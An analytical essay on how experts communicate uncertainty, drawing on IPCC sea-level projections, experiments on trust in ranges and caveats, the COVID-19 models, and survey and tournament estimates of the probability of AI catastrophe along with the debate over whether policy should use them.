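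Under the highest emissions path, the 2007 range was 0.26 to 0.59 metres, and scientists calculated a 5% chance that the parts they had modelled would exceed the upper figure. Suppose there was also a 20% chance that faster ice flow would add half a metre. This figure is invented, since nobody knew the real one. Nearly every outcome with the extra half metre would be above 0.59 metres, so the chance of exceeding that level would be about

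0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

An engineer who built a sea wall for a rise of 0.59 metres, expecting a 5% risk that it would be too low, would face a risk almost five times as large.

The range could also give a false impression of progress. The top of the IPCC's projected range for sea level rise fell from 0.88 metres by 2100 in the 2001 report to 0.59 metres by a slightly earlier date in the 2007 report. Much of the difference came from how the IPCC treated the uncertainties it could calculate, and the earlier end date also lowered the figure. Much faster ice loss was still possible, but a reader comparing the two figures might have concluded that scientists had found the danger to be smaller.

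By 2013 scientists knew enough to include an estimate of rapid ice flow. The IPCC also allowed for errors in its models by describing ranges that contained 90% of the model results as only "likely", which on its scale means a probability of at least 66%. This label meant that the real outcome might fall outside the range more often than the spread of model results implied. But a reader who saw only the final range would not know how much of the adjustment was calculation and how much was judgment.

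The Sixth Assessment, in 2021, separated better-understood processes from poorly understood ones. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, based only on processes in which the authors had at least medium confidence. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes".

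The IPCC showed how this could happen with a storyline, a physically consistent account of how events might unfold, with no probability attached. In it, the floating ice shelves that hold back Antarctica's glaciers break up early, the exposed ice retreats rapidly, and Greenland also loses ice faster than the models project. A chart in the summary for policymakers showed the result as a dashed line above the likely ranges.

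Planners can use a storyline without knowing its probability. A city might build a wall for a rise of 1 metre on foundations strong enough for a higher wall, and watch the Antarctic ice shelves for signs that it should start raising it. But the city can't work out from the storyline how much to spend on those foundations, because that depends on the missing probability. Readers may also give the dashed line too little weight. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, people favoured whatever had a number, and here only the likely range has a probability.

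Estimates of harm from AI can omit processes in the same way. The nine cyberattack models by Murray and her co-authors cannot include losses from a kind of attack that nobody has modelled, however carefully experts estimate each step. Researchers can follow the IPCC's later practice by stating beside the range what they left out and how it could change the result. They may worry that this will reduce trust in their work, but a range given without the omission overstates how much is known in the field.

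### The Seventh Assessment

The IPCC is preparing its Seventh Assessment, which will give more prominence to poorly understood dangers. Stocker, Belcher and colleagues report in *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science for the Forthcoming IPCC Seventh Assessment* that the assessment will include the first dedicated chapter on abrupt changes, "low-likelihood high-impact events" and tipping points. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft on physical science for August to October 2026, so the wording can still change.

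The two scales look likely to stay. The background paper for the February 2026 workshop still refers authors to the 2010 guidance for confidence statements. One aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews, which collect and assess studies by a fixed procedure, could strengthen the IPCC's uncertainty assessments. Such reviews could make it clearer how authors arrive at a confidence level, but they would not put ranges beside the likelihood words.

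The new chapter's title also expresses a probability in words. In the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC defined low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as ones whose probability is low or not well known, but only the first condition justifies the word "low". The World Climate Research Programme, which helped organise a workshop on the subject in November 2025, instead refers to events "of poorly-known likelihood". Policymakers are less likely to mistake that phrase for an estimate.

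## Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often leave out ranges and caveats because they fear readers will trust them less. The US National Academies warned in a report on science communication that people may blame uncertainty on poor science. Doctors and journalists omit uncertainty for similar reasons. If the fear is justified, an AI researcher who lists what a risk model omits will lose influence to one who doesn't.

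A reader can lose trust in a number or in the people who produced it. A minister might doubt one estimate from an AI institute and still believe its other work, which does the institute little harm. The harm is greater if the minister stops trusting the institute itself, because the minister will then doubt everything else it publishes.

### A range or a vague caveat

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured both kinds of trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain, and in a further test on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence warning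 that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Trust in the number averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. The table pools the four online experiments and shows how much each format changed trust, in standard deviations, compared with the estimate alone.

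| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Estimate with a vague caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The caveat lowered both kinds of trust more. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to keep people from taking uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. A caveat without numbers also leaves readers to guess how wrong the figure might be.

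Small differences in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not reliably lower trust in the figure, but replacing the figure with the range lowered it by about a third of a standard deviation. Writing "±99,000" after the figure also lowered trust. Compared with the figure alone, none of the formats lowered trust in the civil servants responsible. Calling the fall "an estimated 116,000" had no effect, even on how uncertain people thought the number was, so an AI company that writes "an estimated 77%" is probably not conveying uncertainty to readers.

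The fourth experiment used a sample of 1,050 adults chosen to resemble the British population. Those hostile to immigration trusted an official migration figure less than others did, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way.

In the BBC test in October 2019, readers of a real news story saw the unemployment rate written as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who completed a survey, the range made the rate seem slightly less certain but did not affect trust in the rate or in the statisticians. About three-quarters of these readers had a degree, so they may resemble officials more than most online samples do. However, they were volunteers who already trusted the statisticians. The range was also narrow, and statisticians measure unemployment every month, whereas nobody has that kind of practice at estimating the chance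 of an AI catastrophe.

Admitting uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments. Experts can therefore admit uncertainty without losing much trust, but they shouldn't expect readers to trust them more for it.

### Ranges that readers overlook

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a vague caveat instead lowered it by 0.26. The caveat also slightly reduced trust in the source, but the range had no reliable effect on it.

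These figures described the present, and officials more often need forecasts. Kerr and colleagues therefore showed 2,309 people in Britain either the average number of daily deaths in the past week or a projection for the next week. The projection was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Adding a range did not reliably change trust in the numbers or their source. The abstract of *Should We or Should We Not Include Confidence Intervals* similarly reports that showing confidence intervals on a chart of projected COVID-19 deaths changed neither how reliable people thought the projection was nor their support for preventive measures.

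But the ranges in the British study did not make the numbers seem more uncertain either. People who saw a range of 371 to 1,081 deaths rated the projection about as certain as people who saw only 591 did. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, doubling or halving the width of a range did not reliably change how uncertain the number seemed. Participants may not have known whether a range of 142,000 was wide for an unemployment figure. Officials also seem to neglect the width of ranges, though the evidence is weaker.

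Ranges may preserve trust partly because readers overlook them. That is reassuring for experts who worry about being ignored, but readers who overlook a range won't learn from it how little is known.

### Trust that the evidence deserves

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* that people can trust sources that don't deserve it and distrust sources that do. Trust is warranted when it matches the quality of the evidence, so a caveat about a weak number should make people believe it less. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, takes this view of van der Bles and colleagues' results in its *Paper Summary*, which says that communicating uncertainty made people less confident in the number, "as it should".

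A good format should therefore lower trust in weak evidence more than in strong evidence. The vague caveat does poorly by this standard, since it caused people to doubt a fairly solid unemployment figure. Ranges should do better, but only if people notice how wide they are. Writers can also tell readers directly how good the evidence is.

In medicine, reviewers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate their certainty in an estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatments, starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as biased methods or conflicting results, and can raise it for strengths such as a very large effect. A low rating means the true effect may differ substantially from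 the estimate. Like the IPCC's confidence levels, the rating describes the evidence and is not a probability.

In June 2020, *The Lancet* published a chart on ways to avoid COVID-19. The chart listed the chance of infection or transmission as 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it, with the certainty of the evidence rated low. The underlying studies were observational, so people who covered their eyes may also have been more careful in other ways, which a confidence interval would not account for.

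Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed versions of this chart to 2,140 American adults in two experiments, reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*. In the second, people rated the information's trustworthiness at an average of 4.07 out of 7 when the evidence was labeled low quality, and 4.68 when the same evidence was labeled high quality. Without a label, the average was 4.48, which was not reliably different from the average with the high-quality label. The low-quality label also made people think eye protection was less effective.

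People thus responded to unlabelled evidence much as if it were good. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people may instead assume the evidence is of middling quality and react more strongly to learning that it is worse than to learning that it is better. Either way, an author who does not say that evidence is weak gains trust that the evidence does not deserve. An official who reads that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 21.5%, without being told the basis for their answers, may likewise respond as if the figure rested on good evidence.

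In the first experiment, people who were better with numbers distinguished more sharply between high- and low-quality evidence. If officials who handle statistics respond the same way, labels could work better on them than on the public, though Schneider and colleagues did not test this.

Labels can also mislead. Calling the evidence "low quality" made eye protection seem less effective, although weak evidence can underestimate an effect as easily as overestimate it. A minister who sees the same label on an estimate of AI risk might conclude that the risk is small. To prevent this, the label could say that the true figure may be much higher or much lower.

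Experts may lose more trust by contradicting each other than by agreeing that the evidence is uncertain. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes research on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Sources tended to seem less credible when half the experts said studies showed a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. AI researchers who disagree about the chance of catastrophe might therefore protect their credibility by first jointly stating what none of them knows.

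### Alarm, support and later corrections

Someone who wants to influence policy may care more about winning support than about being trusted. Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner studied support and trust in five experiments with more than 6,000 American adults in May and June 2020. Cornell's account, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), reports that messages stressing the most alarming projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science.

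Kerr and Schneider's study also found that a one-sided message can win more support. British participants read about a new nuclear power plant in either a persuasive text or a balanced one that gave risks, benefits, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Those who read the balanced text trusted it more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. In a similar test with COVID-19 vaccines, the two texts did equally well on trust and intention to be vaccinated. In both tests, people who started out sceptical or neutral found the balanced text more trustworthy. The texts differed in several ways, so the experiments can't show how much admitting uncertainty contributed to these results.

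An expert who states the uncertainties may thus keep a minister's trust and still lose the argument to someone who leaves them out.

According to Kerr and colleagues' 12-country paper, Kreps and Kriner found that Americans who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number expressed less trust in scientists generally. Kreps and Kriner concluded that a range may be more honest but "comes at a cost of eroding public confidence". They asked about all scientists, while Kerr and colleagues asked only about the people responsible for the number. The range may also have appeared without a central estimate, the format that lowered trust in van der Bles and colleagues' unemployment figures. Neither difference fully explains the conflicting findings, so it would be wrong to say that ranges never lower trust.

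Overconfident projections can also reduce trust when they turn out to be wrong. Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* that Kreps and Kriner found trust in science fell when scientists reversed their projections. Kriner warned that playing down uncertainty can increase support in the short term but do harm later. A disparaging quotation about the models from Andrew Cuomo, then the Democratic governor of New York, cut support for their use by 13%, while Republican criticism had little effect because people expected it. Doubts about an AI risk estimate may likewise do the most damage when they come from someone known for taking the risk seriously.

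Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested more directly what happens when a claim is later contradicted. In November 2020 they asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One version said the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow restrictions to end. The other said it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that restrictions might end. Both groups trusted the representative equally. They then read that the best research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40%.

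Trust fell in both groups, but about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had heard the confident version. Their intention to be vaccinated also fell further. The cautious speaker's range was wrong too, since it did not include 40%. A range therefore seems to offer some protection even when it is wrong, but the explanation and the more hesitant promise may have helped as much. Participants also learned of the error within minutes, much sooner than officials usually would.

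Many people say they want to hear about uncertainty. Wegwarth, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, asked 2,011 German residents to rank four messages about the pandemic. The most popular, chosen by 32.3%, expressed the most uncertainty, in both numbers and words. Another 21.6% preferred the one that expressed it only in words. But 24.9% chose a message that explicitly denied any uncertainty, and 21.1% chose one that didn't mention it. A slim majority therefore preferred a message that acknowledged uncertainty. These were stated preferences, which may not match how people react to a real announcement.

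Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) are behavioural scientists in the Canadian government. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, they conclude that health officials can often communicate uncertainty without harming trust, but should consider the long-term effects as well as the immediate ones.

### Half a million deaths in Britain

On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, projected that COVID-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. The team called that scenario unlikely, but even with moderate measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting the elderly, they expected about 250,000 deaths. A week later the government ordered people to stay at home.

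The first figure is easy to reproduce roughly. Britain had about 65 million people, and the team expected about 80% of them to catch the virus and about 1% of those infected to die:

65,000,000 × 0.80 × 0.01 = 520,000

In an interview, the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta criticised the Imperial team for being very confident in a fatality rate of 1% when nobody could be certain of it. Halving the rate to 0.5% would reduce the estimated deaths from 520,000 to 260,000. A range of estimates based on different fatality rates would have made that assumption visible. It might not have changed the decision, since a government might act to prevent 260,000 deaths as readily as 520,000.

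The Imperial College report projected 2.2 million deaths in the United States if nothing was done, but people repeating the figure could easily leave out that condition. According to *How wrong were the models and why*, published by AIER, a think tank hostile to the Imperial model, Ferguson told a *New York Times* columnist that 2.2 million was the worst case and about 1.1 million the best. The lower figure assumed only modest restrictions, but the report also covered stricter ones with fewer deaths. AIER adds that most governments had already begun to act when the report came out, so the assumption behind the larger figure no longer held.

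*How Good is the Science That Informs Government Policy?*, a critique of the model, calls it "vastly influential" in directing British policy. The timing is consistent with that claim, but it doesn't show what ministers would have done without the projection, since they could also see Italian hospitals filling up and infections rising at home. The Scientist's *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns—and Lost to Slow Action* reports that Ferguson told a parliamentary inquiry that June that restrictions a week earlier could have halved a death toll that then stood at 40,000. He was estimating the deaths caused by delay, which doesn't establish how much his model had influenced ministers.

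*Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* lists the Imperial model among those that "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths. But the gap between 510,000 and 40,000 can't show that the larger figure was wrong, because that figure assumed Britain would take no precautions. The philosopher Schroeder (2021) distinguishes such conditional projections from forecasts, which predict what will actually happen.

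Readers cannot always tell whether a model is making a forecast or a conditional projection. Schroeder found this unclear for an American model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which the White House often cited. In April 2020 the model estimated total American COVID-19 deaths at about 60,000, with a range of roughly 30,000 to 126,000, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*. By early August more than 150,000 Americans had died, so even an official who had planned for the top of the range would have prepared for too few deaths.

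The experts' 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe is also conditional, since it assumes no new precautions. An official who repeats the figure without that condition presents it as an unconditional forecast. If governments then take precautions and no catastrophe follows, people may decide the experts exaggerated, even if the precautions prevented one.

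## Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently cripple humanity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Researchers survey many people to get steadier figures, but the median and mean answers still range from under 1% to over 20%. Part of that gap is real disagreement about AI. The rest arises because researchers asked about different events, over different periods and in different words.

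### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the organisers counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

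The forecasts behind these medians varied widely, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the top quarter gave 1% or more, and the bottom quarter gave answers too small to tell from zero on the organisers' chart.

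Discussion did not close the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. The two groups may have differed from the start in more than expertise. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more worried than those who left.

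Nobody will know until 2100 which group was closer, but some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

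The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and a participant's accuracy was not reliably related to how large they thought the long-term risk was. The record so far therefore gives no good reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the other group's 0.38%. Both figures are also old, since participants submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the question shapes the answer

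In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for several versions of the extinction question, each put to a different group:

- Asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question set no time limit.
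- With the words "within the next 100 years" added, the median was again 5% and the mean 14.4%.
- When the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%.

The last result can't be right if the researchers all hold consistent beliefs. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap between the means is more than twice what chance would normally produce in groups of this size, and a similar gap appeared a year earlier. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making extinction easier to imagine.

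The choice between median and mean matters even more than the wording. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 52%. Their median is 5%, but their mean is 16% because one high answer raises the average. Both figures are correct, but a minister who hears "experts put the risk at 16%" may not realise that most of them put it much lower.

In a recent study, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. In the scenario without new precautions, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 risks. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the mean for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. Five risks still had means above 10%, and all 24 had means of at least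 5%.

The table compares some of these questions. The Samotsvety figure comes from 13 forecasters and appears in a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters | Same | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
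| AI researchers (AI Impacts survey) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Samotsvety forecasters (*Summary of posts*) | Takeover by AI with the wrong goals | By 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5% (mean) |

Someone can consistently give 25% for an AI takeover and 3% for extinction, because people could survive a takeover. The definition of catastrophe makes an even larger difference. Saeri and colleagues note that an earlier tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million, and that estimates from such tournaments for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Their own panel's estimate of 21.5% is at least 60 times higher, but a loss of $100 billion alone, less than a thousandth of the world's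 annual economic output, could count as a catastrophe for the panel.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Under the original definition, readers could have seen experts predict a "catastrophe" that was already happening every year.

The estimates also depend on which experts are asked. Members of Saeri and colleagues' panel rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each figure is based on ratings from 34 to 163 people. People who choose to study a danger probably consider it more serious than colleagues who choose other subjects. Kestin and Soares put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to their Harvard audience. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The Harvard question also specified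 that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may explain part of the difference.

The format of the answer had the most extreme effect on people's estimates. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* quotes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked people to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

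AI researchers' estimates would probably shift less with the question's format, because many of them have already thought about the question and are used to probabilities. But even an effect a hundredth as large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 100,000. Asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99, while showing a list of freak accidents encourages tiny ones. Nobody has an independent measurement to show which format produces more accurate answers.

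### How the qualifications disappear

Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's 3% in the introduction to their research report, which is meant partly for policymakers. They write that "forecasters" estimated "roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century". The tournament had two groups of forecasters, AI experts and superforecasters, and 3% was the experts' median. The paper omits the superforecasters' figure, which was eight times lower, and the spread within each group. In the limitations section, Saeri and colleagues mention that experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, but they don't connect this to the 3%.

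Saeri and colleagues' own results also lost qualifications when summarized. The first takeaway on the study's public website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of 24 areas of risk "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes over the next five years". The next line attributes this to experts' judgments under current trajectories, and a later passage defines catastrophe. But someone who quotes only the first takeaway in a speech will present the experts' judgments as facts about the risks.

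The takeaways leave out the paper's warning about how sensitive the 10% line is to the definitions. They also omit that nobody asked the experts how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. A reader might try to work that out from the headline. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.90^18 ≈ 0.85

But the same event could count under several risks. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the catastrophes always happened together, the probability of at least one would be no higher than 21.5%, the probability of the most likely one. The panel's answers are compatible with both figures.

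The website also states that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as "intolerable", triggering mandatory safeguards. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues had written "likely triggering". The bigger problem, in both versions, is that the percentages only summarise expert belief. An engineer who calls a 10% risk of a dam failing intolerable normally has failure records or a physical model behind the 10%, and a rule written for that kind of number doesn't automatically apply to Saeri and colleagues' percentages.

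Some campaigners keep more of the context. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites the AI Impacts finding that 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, and correctly adds that they were assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. The sentence doesn't mention that the median answer to the same question was 5%, or that 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. All three figures accurately describe the same set of answers, so a writer can alarm or reassure a legislator by choosing which to cite.

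### The argument against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They point out that a probability is not credible without a justification. If two strangers told you there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, you would ask how they knew. In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a good forecasting record, and they argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

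Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes judgment, even for car insurance, but they think that for AI it takes far too much judgment for the estimate to be useful.

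A good theory can let scientists estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. With physics and data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on future inventions and on what governments and companies do about them, and no one has a comparable model of those.

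The remaining basis for a probability of AI catastrophe is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it. A good record on elections might be a reason to listen to a forecaster on AI, but the skill may not carry over to such a different subject, and a forecast for 2100 takes too long to check. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no one could tell from a realistic track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers.

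Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe may be too high on average because of who gives them. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities that discuss it. Averaging many answers cancels errors only when people err in different directions, so it would not remove a bias they share.

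The last part of the argument is political. Limits on AI development would burden companies and users, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that the government needs reasons the public can examine, and that a 10% estimate from experts is not such a reason. They would let forecasters keep publishing their estimates, along with their methods and evidence, and they think forecasts of nearer, better-defined events, such as AI's effect on jobs, can be useful.

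The conclusion that governments should not use the estimates at all depends on the political premise. Without it, the rest of the argument would show only that the estimates are very weak evidence, which a government might still give a little weight.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about rare dangers with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G also knows it but never goes below 1%, so G gives even a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

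They calculate that detecting the tiny difference in skill between F and G would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. But they assume that F and G answer different questions, so one of them will get easier questions by luck, and that luck affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does.

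In a tournament, F and G would normally answer the same questions. They would get identical scores on 99% of them and differ only when the true probability was below 1%. On the logarithmic score, F's average lead per question works out at about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the lead is almost the same number, so its standard deviation is about 0.005. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the average lead is 1.645 times its standard error, which takes

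N ≈ (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

forecasts each. This formula assumes that F's lead follows a bell curve. In fact F gains a little on most rare-event questions and loses much more when one of the events happens, and allowing for that raises the number to about 140,000. With the Brier score, the bell-curve formula gives about 80,000.

These numbers are far smaller than a hundred million or a trillion, but still too large to be practical. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and most of them have no answer yet. Organisers could reduce the number needed to roughly 1,100 to 1,400 by asking only about events with a true probability below 1%, since the other questions provide no evidence about G's habit. But they would have to know in advance which events were that rare.

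Gross exaggeration is easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.99^300, or about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call systematic overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". However, such a test would show only how well someone judges rare events in general, and a good result might not carry over to AI.

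### The case for stating a number

Defenders of the estimates reply that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to answer it. Imagine that a safety rule would cost $10 billion, that it would halve the chance of an AI disaster, and that the disaster would cost $1 trillion. If p is the chance of the disaster without the rule, then the rule is worth its cost when

p × 0.5 × $1,000 billion > $10 billion

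which means when p is above 2%. A minister who accepts the other figures and rejects the rule because the danger is too small is treating p as less than 2%, whether or not anyone says so. Stating the number lets other people challenge it.

This reply is strong, but it doesn't require a precise estimate. The minister only has to decide whether the chance is above or below 2%, and might reject the rule for another reason, such as fairness. The minister also needs to know how much the rule would reduce the risk, which hardly any of the surveys cover. Saeri and colleagues' two scenarios come closest, but their description of "pragmatic" precautions is vague, so experts may have imagined different policies.

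Giving numbers also reveals disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show that people interpret the same number very differently, and they would call someone an optimist only at a figure about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had said only "optimist", nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding. Before the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy and the general who wrote "a fair chance" had no number to alert them to theirs.

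Comparing numbers can also show where people disagree. The 2022 participants who were most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-range questions, according to a passage quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Much of their dispute must therefore have been about something other than the near future. The institute could later show how badly both groups had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics only because participants had given percentages.

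A change in a forecast can be informative even when its level is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, users' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It jumped to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. A minister could have used the rise as a warning without believing that 34% or 70% was exactly right. But those forecasters could follow troop movements from week to week, whereas there is much less agreement about which events should change an estimated probability of extinction by AI, or by how much.

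### What the forecasting record supports

Friedman and colleagues' study of nearly 900,000 forecasts about world politics provides the best evidence that people can make meaningful fine distinctions in their subjective probabilities. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and found that this reduced accuracy. With three categories, like low, medium and high confidence, forecasts of 70% and 95% both became 83.3%.

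Using the seven phrases that US intelligence agencies recommend worsened the average Brier score by only 0.7%, while using three categories worsened it by 11.8%. The scores of the best forecasters, called superforecasters, worsened far more, by 6.1% with the seven phrases and 236% with the three categories. An organisation that requires everyone to write "likely" or "high confidence" therefore loses the most information from its best forecasters.

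The findings of Friedman and colleagues count against the view that subjective judgments about a complicated world can never justify a precise number, but they do not show that the precision of AI catastrophe estimates is justified. The study used questions that could be settled before the project ended, and the average forecast looked 76 days ahead. Participants found out whether they had been right and could learn from it. Many of the questions, such as whether a candidate would win an election, also had obvious precedents.

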